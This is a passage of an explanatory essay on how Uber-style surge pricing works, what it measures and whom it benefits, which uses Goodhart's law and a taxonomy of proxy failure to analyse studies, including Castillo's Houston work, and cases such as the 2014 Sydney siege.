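# Proxy failure in surge pricing and other automated pricing

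## How surge pricing works and what it measures

Surge pricing automatically raises fares in ride-hailing apps when ride requests exceed the number of drivers available nearby. Companies such as Uber and Lyft in the United States and Didi in China match riders with drivers, set the price of the trip and keep part of it. Uber's drivers use their own cars and choose their own hours, so the company cannot order more of them onto the road at busy times, but it can change the price. A higher fare leads some riders to wait or travel another way, and higher pay gives drivers a reason to head for the busy area. Uber's *Rider price and driver fare*, a page of company history, dates the practice to 2011.

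The algorithm that sets surge prices can act only on what it records or forecasts, such as requests, idle cars and predicted trips. Riders and drivers care about other things, such as whether a ride home is affordable or an evening's work pays enough. A price that improves the recorded figures often helps them too, but it can also leave them worse off.

### One pricing cycle

Uber divides its map into hexagons and calculates a surge multiplier for each one, which scales the standard fare at a given place and time. *Real-time Data Infrastructure at Uber* (2021) describes a program that gathers trip data and the status of riders and drivers over a window of time, runs a machine-learning algorithm on them and stores the multiplier for each hexagon. The calculation excludes messages that arrive late, and Uber's engineers accepted some missing data in order to keep the data fresh.

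Surge pricing has to account for future conditions as well as current ones, because a driver who sees a higher price needs time to arrive. Uber's job advertisement *Staff Optimization Engineer, Dynamic Pricing* lists the surge team's work in order: understand the state of the market, forecast demand, make predictions with machine-learning models, solve optimisation problems across the network, and price each rider session, meaning one visit to the app to look at a fare. Uber similarly tells the public that surge prices depend mainly on current demand and driver availability, and also on forecast conditions. Staff can cap the surge during a major emergency.

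Suppose a zone has had 30 requests in the last few minutes and has 20 idle cars. Its supply ratio, meaning requests divided by available drivers, is 1.5, and anything above 1 is a shortage of drivers. If the forecast for the next few minutes is the same, the algorithm might set a multiplier of 1.6. Riders see the higher fare before they request, and drivers who are logged in but not on a trip see the zone highlighted on a heatmap. If the elasticity of requests (the percentage change in requests for a one per cent change in price) is −0.5, requests fall to about 24, since 30 × 1.6^−0.5 ≈ 23.7. If two drivers also come over from neighbouring zones, the ratio drops to about 1.1, and the next cycle starts from there.

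The numbers in this example are invented, including the step from a ratio of 1.5 to a multiplier of 1.6, for which Uber has published no formula. But in real surge pricing, as in the example, a count taken after a price is set includes riders' reaction to that price. The second count shows that 24 people want a ride at 1.6, but how many would want one at 1.0 can now only be estimated.

A multiplier of 1.6 raises a standard $20 fare to $32. *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2015) reports that Uber's take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, was 20 per cent in 2015. At that rate, the multiplier would have raised the driver's share from $16 to $25.60 and Uber's from $4 to $6.40.

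The cycle has become much faster since then. Chen and colleagues found prices changing at five-minute intervals. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) says that prices update second by second. Uber's *Software Engineer*, another recruitment text for the surge team, gives a figure of hundreds of thousands of pricing decisions per second.

### From one multiplier to two separate prices

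Riders stopped seeing the multiplier before drivers did. In June 2016, MacRumors (2016) reported that Uber was replacing its surge pop-up screens with an upfront fare, a total shown before the rider requests a trip, and that the only sign of surge would be a faint line about increased demand. (Uber's own timeline dates upfront pricing on UberX, its standard service, to 2014.) Drivers were still paid by miles and minutes. Uber predicted the rider's fare but calculated the driver's pay from the actual trip, so the two could differ and Uber sometimes kept extra money, as Kokalitcheva (2016) explained in *Here's Why Uber Sometimes Pockets Extra Money From Rides*.

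Uber next changed drivers' surge pay from a multiplier to a flat bonus. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) compares the two designs; Nazerzadeh worked at Uber as well as at a university. Under the multiplier, a heatmap reading of 1.6x raises the standard fare of every trip from that area by 60 per cent, which adds $4.80 to an $8 fare and $24 to a $40 fare. Under the flat bonus, a reading of $7.8 adds $7.80 to each trip, with some adjustment for very long ones. The two designs pay the same on a $13 fare. Uber said it wanted to make earnings more dependable. The multiplier had also given drivers a reason to refuse short trips during a surge. By this time Uber set rider prices and driver payments separately, which Garg and Nazerzadeh call decoupled pricing.

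Uber later replaced pay by time and distance with upfront fares for drivers as well. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reports that Uber had made the change in 24 US cities and extended it to most of its US markets in August of that year. A company spokesman named base fares, estimated trip length and duration, real-time demand at the destination and surge as factors, but did not answer when the reporters asked whether the list was complete. Sam Vance, a driver in Columbus, Ohio, showed them the record of a 20.9-mile trip for which the rider had paid $30. Vance got $14, Uber got $13 and the rest went to sales tax. At Vance's previous average of a dollar a mile, the trip would have paid about $21. Uber replied that Vance's trips were not necessarily representative of its usual take.

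The driver's fare now also depends on the distance to the pickup. Uber fixes the rider's price before the rider requests a trip, and so before any driver accepts. A driver who comes from further away therefore earns more for the same trip, and Uber keeps less of the fare, as the company pointed out in 2026. Its take rate used to be a fixed percentage and is now whatever share of the fare is left after paying the driver. Uber tells drivers that the upfront fare still includes the surge amount and that the trip request also shows it separately. A rider who pays a surge price can no longer work out from it what the driver will receive.

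### What the system can and cannot observe

Uber mentions all of the quantities below in its descriptions of its pricing, without ranking them.

| Quantity | What it records | Public source |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Riders who asked for a trip | *Real-time Data Infrastructure at Uber* |
| Conversion | Share of sessions that end in a request | Uber, recruitment text |
| Pickup time | Time a driver needs to reach the rider | Uber, 2026 comment |
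| Completed trips | Trips finished in a given area and period, or "throughput" | Uber, recruitment text |
| Driver state | Offline, idle, driving to a pickup, or carrying a passenger | *Real-time Data Infrastructure at Uber* |

Driver state also yields the utilisation rate, the share of drivers' logged-in time spent with a passenger aboard.

These records don't distinguish a nurse on the way to a night shift from someone who would be just as happy to walk. If both see a $32 fare and close the app, each counts as one session without a request. The records also omit a driver's fuel and repair costs and what else the driver could have done with the hour. People who expect a surge and take the bus without opening the app leave no session, so conversion can look healthy despite their absence.

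In a notice to California drivers, Uber explained that it was withdrawing a feature that let them set their own fare multiplier because 80 per cent of riders matched with a driver above 1x had declined the higher fare and had not requested another Uber ride. The figure is precise about events inside the app, but it doesn't show whether those riders went with Lyft, found another way home or stayed where they were.

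### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measured or predicted quantity that a system optimises in place of the intended outcome, which is the result the price should bring about. The intended outcome must be stated separately for riders, drivers and the platform, since a shorter wait, better hourly earnings and higher revenue are different things. The conversion rate becomes a proxy when the algorithm changes prices to raise it, not when the platform merely records it.

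The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia printed the following year as "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Goodhart's law holds that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart later explained, in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that central banks increasingly used the money supply to guide their efforts to control inflation in the early 1970s. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted.

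In the terms used above, the money supply was the proxy and low inflation was the intended outcome. The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart called his original version a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The law describes a tendency, and it predicts little about surge pricing until someone specifies the proxy, the outcome and how the two diverge.

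### What Uber says the price is for

No public document gives Uber's objective function, the mathematical expression that the pricing algorithm maximises. The company has published only a purpose and the names of some measures. On its public page, Uber presents surge as a way to restore the balance between riders and drivers and so keep the service reliable. As evidence it cites Las Vegas, where the authorities banned surge pricing in 2020 as part of their response to Covid. Uber says that reliability fell dramatically and that the governor later created an exemption, but the page gives no figures. Uber's job advertisements describe the same mission of "marketplace reliability", most recently *Senior Machine Learning Engineer, Dynamic Pricing* (2026).

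In the older and more specific *Software Engineer* text, Uber says that the surge team generates billions of dollars in gross bookings, the total value of what customers pay, "by efficiently balancing between request conversion and rider welfare". The team also measures gains and losses in trip throughput and rider welfare, and optimises them in real time. A platform can count conversions and trips but not rider welfare, which Uber does not define. If it means rider surplus, the amount riders would have paid beyond the fare, the team has to estimate it from how riders respond to different prices. The balance does not include drivers, although Uber says in the *Staff Optimization Engineer* text that surge contributes significantly to their earnings.

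Uber's job advertisements are first-hand evidence, and the company has little reason to misdescribe the daily work to people who will soon be doing it. But Uber wrote them to attract applicants, and they contain no weights or constraints. Research by Uber's own staff adds a little more. In *Dynamic Pricing and Matching in Ride-Hailing Platforms*, Korolko, Woodard and colleagues evaluated a scheme that adjusts prices and waiting times together, using price variability, capacity utilisation, trip throughput and welfare. The live system may use other measures. Garg and Nazerzadeh's model assumes a goal for the platform, which could be profit or welfare, and uses driver pay to ensure that every requested ride finds a driver.

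### What outsiders have been able to measure

In 2015 Chen and two fellow computer scientists at Northeastern University tried to infer how Uber's surge pricing worked from its behaviour. They wrote a script that imitated Uber's rider app and ran 43 copies of it for two weeks in midtown Manhattan and then two weeks in downtown San Francisco. Every five seconds each copy logged the eight nearest cars, the estimated wait and the surge multiplier. The researchers treated visible cars as supply and cars that vanished as demand, because a car leaves the map when its driver accepts a ride. When they tested the method on a replay of New York taxi records, it detected 97 per cent of the cars and 95 per cent of the disappearances. But unlike Uber, they could not tell whether a driver had accepted a ride or logged off, and they could not see requests from riders who got no car.

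They found that Uber divided each city into surge areas, probably drawn by hand, and priced each one independently. The multiplier rose as the gap between supply and demand narrowed and as the estimated wait grew. They reasonably inferred from this that Uber wanted to keep some slack in its supply of cars. But regression models that predicted the next multiplier from the supply-demand gap, the estimated wait and the current multiplier explained only 37 to 57 per cent of its variation. Either the algorithm used data that outsiders could not see, or the prices were very noisy.

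Manhattan had no surge 86 per cent of the time and San Francisco 43 per cent. The surge multiplier peaked at 2.8 in Manhattan and 4.1 in San Francisco. About 40 per cent of surges lasted a single five-minute interval. When one area surged above its neighbours, the fraction of newly appearing cars there rose by only 3.7 per cent on average, and in five of the six areas studied more cars moved out. Demand fell more clearly. Over short periods and small areas, surge seems to have worked mainly by turning riders away, though the researchers acknowledged that the effect across a whole city could differ. They also noticed that random users were getting the previous interval's multiplier for 20 to 30 seconds at a time, which Uber's engineers traced to a bug.

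Uber has since replaced both the five-minute clock and the visible multiplier. The inputs may have changed too. In an early test, Chen and colleagues opened all 43 apps in places where they expected no surge, and the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour. In 2026, Uber argued that a burst of people checking fares can look like a spike in demand and move the price. The cases differ, though, because the 2026 users were asking for quotes on particular routes.

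For *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check fares on Uber and Lyft. Across 30 routes, it found a median gap of 42.4 per cent between the lowest and highest groups of prices for the same trip at nearly the same time. Uber responded that the differences come from market conditions that shift within seconds, and it says it does not personalise fares, although it does personalise promotions. Consumer Reports could not determine why prices differed because it could not control for driver supply, routing or the precision of each phone's location, data that outside researchers generally cannot get.

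Uber has not published basic details such as the rule that turns a forecast into a price, or how much weight it gives conversion relative to rider welfare. On 14 July 2026, Mike Lee, chair of the US Senate's antitrust subcommittee, wrote to the heads of Uber and Lyft. Lee (2026) asked them to identify every category of data used to determine a rider's fare and, separately, a driver's pay. He also asked them to state whether they now calculate the two independently, and to disclose any experiments meant to estimate how much a rider will pay.

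## What the price is meant to achieve, and for whom

Writers on surge pricing judge it by at least six outcomes. A platform can count two of them, completed trips and short waits. Economists use three more to measure who gains: rider surplus, driver surplus and the platform's profit. The sixth, total welfare, is the sum of those three plus any tax revenue.

A rider who would have paid $60 for a trip and pays $40 has a surplus of $20. A driver who would have accepted $10 and receives $30 also has a surplus of $20. The fare cancels out of total welfare, because every dollar a rider pays goes to someone else whose surplus is counted. Total welfare therefore rises when more worthwhile trips take place or when trips take less time.

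### One price, several best answers

This example uses invented numbers for one zone over one hour, with a standard fare of $20, and leaves out the value of waiting time. Fifteen riders would each pay up to $60 for a trip, five up to $40 and ten up to $20. Fifteen drivers are already in the zone and will take any trip that pays them at least $10. Five more will come over if a trip pays them at least $20. The platform keeps 25 per cent of the fare, passes the rest to the driver and has no other costs. If there are more riders than cars, the riders who get one are chosen at random. If there are more cars than riders, the drivers already in the zone get the trips.

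| | Fare $20 (1x) | Fare $40 (2x) | Fare $60 (3x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders who request | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Drivers willing to work | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Completed trips | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Idle drivers left over | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rider surplus | $350 | $300 | $0 |
| Driver surplus | $75 | $350 | $525 |
| Platform's profit | $75 | $200 | $225 |
| Total welfare | $500 | $850 | $750 |

No single price is best on every measure. Riders as a group do best at $20, even though half of them get no car. Completed trips and total welfare peak at $40. Drivers and the platform do best at $60, and pickups would probably be quickest there too, because some cars are idle. The trip count is the same at $20 and $60, but rider surplus is $350 at $20 and zero at $60.

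A platform that sets driver pay separately from the fare, as Uber now does, could also keep the fare at $40 and cut drivers' pay from $30 to $20 a trip without losing any of the 20 drivers. Riders would notice no difference, and total welfare would stay at $850. But driver surplus would fall from $350 to $150, and the platform's profit would double to $400.

### A concert and an outage

Much of the early case for surge pricing came from Uber. In *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, Jonathan Hall, Cory Kendrick and Chris Nosko compared two busy nights in New York. Hall was Uber's head of economic research and Kendrick was an Uber data scientist. Nosko, of the University of Chicago, had access to Uber's internal data but received no payment from the company. The three judged the outcome by total surplus, the sum of riders' and producers' gains.

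After a sold-out Ariana Grande concert ended at Madison Square Garden on 21 March 2015, the number of people opening the app nearby peaked at four times its earlier level. Over the next 75 minutes, the surge multiplier was above 1 for 35 minutes and reached 1.8. The number of drivers in the area peaked at twice its earlier level. Requests increased far less than app openings, because many people saw the price and either left or waited. The share of requests that ended in a completed trip did not change, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes. Drivers earned $3,520 from trips that began in that period, instead of the $3,078 the same trips would have paid at normal fares.

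The comparison night was New Year's Eve, when a technical fault switched off surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes, starting at 1.24 a.m. on 1 January 2015. The price fell from 2.7 times the standard fare to the standard fare during one of the busiest hours of Uber's year. Riders quickly took the available cars, waits lengthened and the completion rate fell sharply. The fault is better evidence than the concert because it removed surge when demand clearly justified it.

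Neither night shows how much of the benefit came from extra drivers. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have headed for the concert because they knew when it would end, and the New Year's fault also destroyed the data on driver numbers. As described above, Chen and colleagues found only a small movement of cars towards surging areas. A sudden fall from 2.7 to 1 also differs from never having surge pricing, because some riders had probably been waiting for the price to drop and would all have requested at once.

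Another weakness of the completion rate as a measure of success is that it is calculated only from ride requests, so it leaves out people who open the app, see the fare and give up. In the worked example, the completion rate is 50 per cent at $20 and 100 per cent at both $40 and $60, even though riders gain nothing at $60.

Hall and colleagues also argue that surge pricing gives rides to the people who value them most, because those who still request a ride at the higher price have worse alternatives. But they observed willingness to pay, which depends on riders' money as well as their alternatives. A rider with $200 to spare and a bus stop outside may accept a price that a rider with $30 and no bus turns down. Economists who add up surplus accept this because they count a dollar equally whoever holds it. It becomes a problem only when someone treats the result as a ranking of need.

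### Houston in 2017

A more complete assessment needs an estimate of what would have happened without surge pricing, including who would have opened the app and which drivers would have gone out to work. *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) makes that estimate with Uber's data, and an earlier draft (Castillo, 2020) describes the study design in detail.

The data cover about half a million trips in central Houston from 16 March to 8 April 2017. Lyft was absent from the city from 2014 until May 2017, so Uber had no ride-hailing competitor. Castillo could see every open app, including those of riders who looked at a fare but did not request a ride. The model divides the area into 1,681 hexagons about 400 metres across and time into two-minute periods. Riders decide whether to open the app and then whether to request a ride, and drivers decide when to start work, where to wait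 and when to stop. The model assigns cars with a matching procedure close to Uber's and sets the multipliers with the algorithm Uber used at the time, which Castillo was not allowed to disclose.

The main difficulty is that multipliers are usually high when many people badly want a ride, so a simple comparison would make riders look almost indifferent to price. Castillo solved this by using the algorithm's rounding of multipliers to the nearest tenth. Leaving aside a smoothing step, two places with recommended multipliers of 1.24 and 1.26 had practically the same conditions, but riders saw 1.2 in one and 1.3 in the other, so the difference in their requests is the effect of price alone. For waiting time, Castillo compared riders in the same hexagon in the same two minutes, one of whom might have a car at the door while the other's car had to go round the block.

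Riders were very insensitive to price once they had opened the app. The average elasticity was about −0.18, so a fare 10 per cent higher would lose less than 2 per cent of requests. Riders behaved as if a minute of waiting cost them $2.63. Castillo lists possible reasons for this very high figure, including airport trips, passengers travelling together and employers who pay the fare. Drivers responded moderately to surge. If a driver was equally likely to go in any of four directions, raising the multiplier in one of them from 1 to 1.5 would increase the probability of choosing it from 25 to about 30 per cent.

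Castillo had to estimate slower responses using data from elsewhere. In an experiment with 177,349 people, Uber had given one-week discounts to randomly chosen riders in five Latin American cities, and Castillo used the result to estimate how riders respond to prices they know in advance. The equivalent estimate for drivers came from an experiment in Boston. Houston may differ from all of these places, though the draft reports that the direction of the results stays the same across a wide range of values.

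Castillo then compared surge pricing with uniform pricing, under which one multiplier applies everywhere and at all times. The table gives the effect of surge as a percentage of gross revenue. It includes Castillo's Stanford thesis, *Essays on the economics of ride hailing*, because the estimates changed considerably between versions.

| Version | Total welfare | Rider surplus | Driver surplus | Platform's current profit |
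|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | +3.53 | +6.97 | −1.97 | −1.42 |
| Draft, October 2020 | +1.59 | +5.25 | −1.81 | −1.77 |
| *Econometrica*, 2025 | +2.15 | +3.57 | −0.98 | −0.50 |

In the published version, then, surge pricing is worth $3.57 to riders for every $100 of gross revenue, and it costs drivers 98 cents and Uber 50 cents in current profit. The signs agree across all three versions, which is more reassuring than any one of the figures. These are gains from surge, which are small beside the gains from having ride-hailing at all. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, cites an estimate that riders gained $1.60 in surplus for every dollar they spent on UberX. (This Jonathan Hall is an economist at the University of Alabama, not the one at Uber.)

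Surge pricing raises prices at busy times, but according to the draft it helps riders and hurts drivers because it lets Uber charge less on average. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2018) describes how prices that are too low can cause a wild goose chase, in which cars spend their time driving to distant pickups. With only one price for the whole week, Uber would have to keep it high at all times to avoid this. With surge pricing it can charge less in quiet hours, and drivers then earn less.

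The result for drivers therefore depends on what Uber would charge without surge. The draft assumes that Uber would pick the uniform price that is best for riders, a multiplier of about 1.25. If the average price is held constant instead, drivers and Uber both gain slightly from surge, and riders still gain much more. Drivers save about five times as much time per trip as riders do, but in the model a driver's minute is worth only what the driver earns, which was little more than the minimum wage, so the riders' savings are worth more in dollars.

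Averages for riders and drivers also hide differences within each group. In the published version, riders at all income levels benefit, and in the draft, low-income riders benefit most because the average price is lower. Among drivers, surge does the most harm to those who work long hours, especially women. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* reports that in two Chinese cities, surge could raise drivers' income overall, but full-time drivers gained least.

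### What the price level suggests about Uber's goal

Another result in the draft bears directly on the undisclosed objective. Castillo scaled all the multipliers up and down and recalculated who gained. Rider surplus peaked at exactly the level Uber had chosen, while total welfare peaked at an average multiplier of 1.35 to 1.4, well above that level. Driver surplus and short-run profit rose with the price across the whole range tested.

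Castillo infers from Uber's behaviour that in 2017 the company was giving up profit to keep riders satisfied, on the theory that this would make it more valuable later. If so, rider surplus was itself a proxy, and long-run shareholder value was the intended outcome. But a platform that put weight on riders, drivers and profit could have chosen the same price. Castillo tests that alternative in an appendix and finds very similar welfare results. The abstract of the published article does not repeat the finding about the price level. It describes Uber as setting the overall price level in the uniform-pricing case, and its reference to "current profits" is consistent with a longer horizon but doesn't establish one. The claim that Uber priced to maximise rider surplus is therefore best attributed to the 2020 draft.

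Even if the finding is correct, it may no longer apply. Uber had never made an annual profit when Castillo wrote the draft, and a company still trying to win customers has reasons to price low that an established one may lack. Drivers were also paid differently then. In Houston, a driver received the surged fare minus a booking fee and a commission of 24 to 28 per cent, so a higher fare automatically meant higher pay.

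### Fares and driver pay in 2026

Recent evidence on Uber and Lyft looks less favourable to riders and drivers, but it is weaker on surge because none of it compares a city with surge pricing to the same city without it.

The Consumer Reports press release gives a median gap of about 50 per cent for the fare tests described earlier, rather than 42.4. Discounts explain much of the spread in some examples. In the Phoenix area, 18 volunteers recorded an Uber fare at 5.47 p.m. The fares ranged from roughly $55 to $60 before discounts, a difference of about 9 per cent, and from $41.21 to $56.96 after discounts, a difference of 38 per cent. But on a Florida route, one volunteer saw $94.96 and another $65.95 at the same time, with no discount on either fare.

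Uber replied that over 80 per cent of the original fares in the data it received were within 5 per cent of the median for the route. It added that a screenshot gives the time only to the minute and that the app briefly holds a fare after showing it, so two screenshots from the same minute may record prices from different moments. These are fair objections to treating every difference as deliberate. They also mean that the tests cannot show what the algorithm maximises, since the same spread of fares could come from a platform that balances supply and demand finely or from one that tries to find out what each rider will pay.

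The evidence on discounts is more relevant to proxy failure. Consumer Reports judged nearly 11 per cent of the advertised discounts to be fake. In one case Uber showed a volunteer a fare of $65.95 next to a crossed-out $82.08, while 40 others on the route saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. Uber says that its "Fares lower than usual" banner compares the fare with past prices and does not advertise a discount. Whatever the intention, a crossed-out price could raise conversion by persuading more riders to request a trip, without making the trip cheaper or the riders better off.

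The main dispute about driver pay is how to count insurance. In 12 in-person tests in Portland, Oregon, Consumer Reports found that the companies kept between 43 and 49.5 per cent of the fare. Uber puts its US take rate at about 20 per cent after insurance costs. By its figures, insurance made up 31 per cent of an average fare in California and 15 per cent in Texas in December 2025. Uber also objects that the Portland drivers were within a few feet of the riders, so they earned almost nothing for the pickup and the company's share looked larger than usual.

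*Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) describes an analysis of the take rate over a longer period by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. He used nine years of records from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, covering about 50,000 trips. Uber's share rose from between 15 and 20 per cent about a decade ago to more than 50 per cent in some cities in 2026. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026), the drivers' pay hardly changed from year to year while fares rose. The records cover many trips but very few drivers, all of them in the South. Jalopnik also describes a charge for insurance and operating expenses that takes nearly 20 per cent of the fare. Leaving it out would close much of the gap between Sherman's figure and Uber's, though probably not all.

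Gridwise, which collects data on gig work, has a much broader sample. *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (Shibu, 2026) reports Gridwise's figures for 2025, drawn from about a billion ride-hailing and delivery tasks. The average fare on Uber and Lyft rose 9.6 per cent, from $21.58 to $23.66. Drivers' gross pay rose 3.6 per cent per trip and 4.1 per cent per hour, while average platform fees rose about 33 per cent. Uber replied that the data covered "a very small fraction" of workers and that its own share of fares had been flat or slightly falling.

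The trend has since become less one-sided. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) reports that the median Uber fare in the second quarter of 2026 was 10.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Uber's average fee per trip was 14 per cent higher. But drivers' average gross pay per trip also reached a record, $15.78. Gridwise notes that more riders were choosing premium services, which raises fares and fees even if no service becomes more expensive.

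Gross pay leaves out drivers' costs and unpaid waiting, so it is not driver surplus. A take rate is an even worse measure, since a driver earns more from 60 per cent of a $30 fare than from 80 per cent of a $20 one. The American figures do suggest that fares and driver pay can now diverge, as does a study of 258 British drivers announced in the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing ...* (2025). This evidence weakens the old assumption that most of what a rider pays in surge reaches the driver.

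### Proxy failure and conflict of interest

Suppose that fares are rising, drivers are getting a smaller share and Uber is making more money. If Uber wants profit, its pricing algorithm is working as intended. Drivers and riders have a complaint about whose interests the price serves, although many people would call this a failure of the algorithm.

In a proxy failure, the platform improves the figure it measures but ends up with less of what it wanted. This differs from a conflict of interest, in which the platform gets what it wanted and other people are worse off. Let G(p) measure how well price p serves the platform's own goal, and let p\* be the price that scores best on the proxy. There is a proxy failure if some other available price p′ gives G(p′) > G(p\*). There is a conflict of interest if p\* is the best price for G but riders or drivers would be better off at another one.

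Fixing a proxy helps whoever chose the goal, but it may not help anyone else. In the worked example, a platform that wants profit but maximises completed trips charges $40 and makes $200, when it could have charged $60 and made $225. This proxy failure leaves riders $300 better off. If the platform corrected it, total welfare would fall from $850 to $750.

A simple test follows from the definition. Imagine that the people who run the pricing system could see every consequence of a price, for everyone, and could change it without cost. Would they change it, judging only by their own goal? If they would, the price is a proxy failure. If they would leave it alone and riders or drivers would still prefer another price, it is a conflict of interest. (A bug, such as the outdated multipliers that Chen and colleagues found, is neither, because the system was not doing what its designers had specified.)

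Nobody outside Uber knows the goal, but the test can be run for each plausible goal to see whether the answer changes. For Castillo's Houston results, it does. If Uber wanted rider surplus, the loss to drivers was a conflict of interest and Uber chose to give up the profit. If Uber wanted current profit, its prices were much too low and the policy failed by its own standard. The answer can also depend on the time horizon. A fare increase that raises profit this quarter but drives riders away over the following two years is a conflict of interest when judged over the quarter and a proxy failure when judged over the two years.

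The 2026 evidence looks more like a conflict of interest so far. Consumer Reports puts Uber's ride-hailing profit at nearly $7.9 billion in 2025, up from almost $2.1 billion in 2019. In a Gridwise survey of 1,000 ride-hailing and delivery customers, reported by Shibu, 60.4 per cent said they had cut back on the apps because of higher prices. Large cutbacks would mean that high fares were defeating their own purpose, but both companies were still growing, so either the cutbacks were small or new customers made up for them.

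How a platform responds when it learns the consequences of a price is also evidence of what the price was meant to achieve. If a company reverses a price at its own expense, that is some evidence that the price was not what it wanted.

### The Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in Martin Place, in Sydney's business district. As people nearby tried to leave, ride requests exceeded the available cars, and Uber's fares rose to several times the normal level. Uber at first defended the increase as a way to bring more drivers into the area. Later that day, after strong public criticism, it made rides out of the district free and promised refunds to those who had already paid, while continuing to pay drivers the higher rate. It later apologised for not stopping surge pricing at once.

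The pricing system had not malfunctioned, judging by the quantities it recorded, because a siege and the end of a concert both produce a burst of app openings and a shortage of cars. But willingness to pay was a worse measure of need during the siege. After a concert, a person who refuses to pay double can usually wait half an hour or take the subway, so refusal is a tolerable sign that the trip matters less. During the siege, nearly everyone close by had an urgent reason to leave, so a high fare would mostly have sorted them by ability to pay. An office worker whose employer pays for travel could accept A$100, while a cleaner on the same street might have to walk.

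By the test above, this was a proxy failure, because Uber learned what its prices were doing and changed them at its own expense. But it did so after public criticism, which itself harmed the company, so it may have cared about the people in Martin Place, its reputation, or both. The verdict is the same either way, because a company that cared only about long-run profit would also have regretted the surge. It would change only for a company that cared about nothing beyond that day's fares.

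The correction also separated two functions that the multiplier had combined. Higher pay still gave drivers a reason to come, but riders no longer had to outbid one another. Making rides free does not itself increase the number of cars, however. When the price deters nobody, as on New Year's Eve in New York, the available cars go to whoever requests first or happens to be nearest, regardless of need.

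## How optimising a proxy goes wrong

The theory of Goodhart's law explains how a platform can choose the wrong price by optimising a figure that used to track its goal. Most of this theory comes from machine learning, where engineers train a program to maximise a score, but it applies to any score. Uber has not published its objective, so the pricing examples below assume both a goal and a proxy.

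### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can go wrong. Garrabrant had introduced them in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using height as a proxy for basketball skill. Taller people tend to play better, but the tallest person in a crowd is probably not its best player (the regressional mechanism). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would probably have struggled to play (extremal). Playing basketball does not make people taller (causal). If a team recruits by stated height, players who want to be chosen will lie about theirs (adversarial).

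| Mechanism | Condition | In surge pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the goal plus some error, so a high score tends to contain a high error | Of 50 candidate prices, the one with the highest forecast of trips probably has a forecast that is too high |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal | A rule learned from multipliers of 1 to 2 may fail at 5, when every driver nearby has already come |
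| Causal | The proxy and the goal were correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Completion rates are high where cars are plentiful, but a platform can also raise them by pricing riders out |
| Adversarial | Other people have their own goals and respond to the use of the proxy | Drivers log off together so that the app records a shortage |

In the causal case, whether riders benefit from a higher completion rate depends largely on how the platform raises it. If the platform attracts more cars to a zone, the completion rate rises and service improves, because having plenty of cars causes both. Raising the fare until most riders give up improves only the completion rate. This second method is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades.

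The extremal mechanism comes in two versions. The platform's model may be too simple. For example, a straight line can fit riders' response to multipliers between 1 and 2 but miss a curve that matters at a multiplier of 5. Or riders' behaviour may change at some point, for example when the fare passes that of an ordinary taxi and they stop opening the app.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They are describing a powerful program whose own search can produce adversaries. A ride-hailing market includes drivers with their own interests from the start, so adversarial problems can appear early.

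### Telling the mechanisms apart

Suppose riders in zones with high completion rates have usually been more likely to return the following month. A platform therefore raises the completion rate in some zones from 80 to 98 per cent by charging more, but riders there return no more often than before. This failure could be causal, because the platform forced the rate up, or extremal, because the platform had rarely seen a rate of 98 per cent.

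*Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a way to tell whether the failure is causal or extremal. Causal failure does not occur when one only looks for cases in which the proxy is already high, instead of raising it. The platform should therefore look at zones that reached 98 per cent without a price increase, perhaps because many drivers live nearby. If riders in those zones come back more often, a rate of 98 per cent is still a good sign and the price increase broke the link, so the failure is causal. If they don't, the old pattern does not hold at rates as high as 98 per cent, and the failure is extremal. If there are no such zones, the platform can only find out by running an experiment.

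Regressional error affects ordinary scores as well as extreme ones, and its size can be predicted from the noise in the data. If the platform picked the ten zones with the best completion rates in one week, their average would probably fall the next week even if nothing had changed. Demski and Garrabrant compare the regressional case to interpolation, which means estimating within the range of the data, and the extremal case to extrapolation beyond it.

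Driver log-offs fit two of the mechanisms at once. "Adversarial" refers to who broke the link between the supply ratio and real scarcity, and "causal" refers to how they broke it. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse the "cobra effect" in the same way. In the story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. This was adversarial because the breeders had their own goal, and causal because they pursued it by raising the count of dead snakes directly.

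### Why rare, large errors matter

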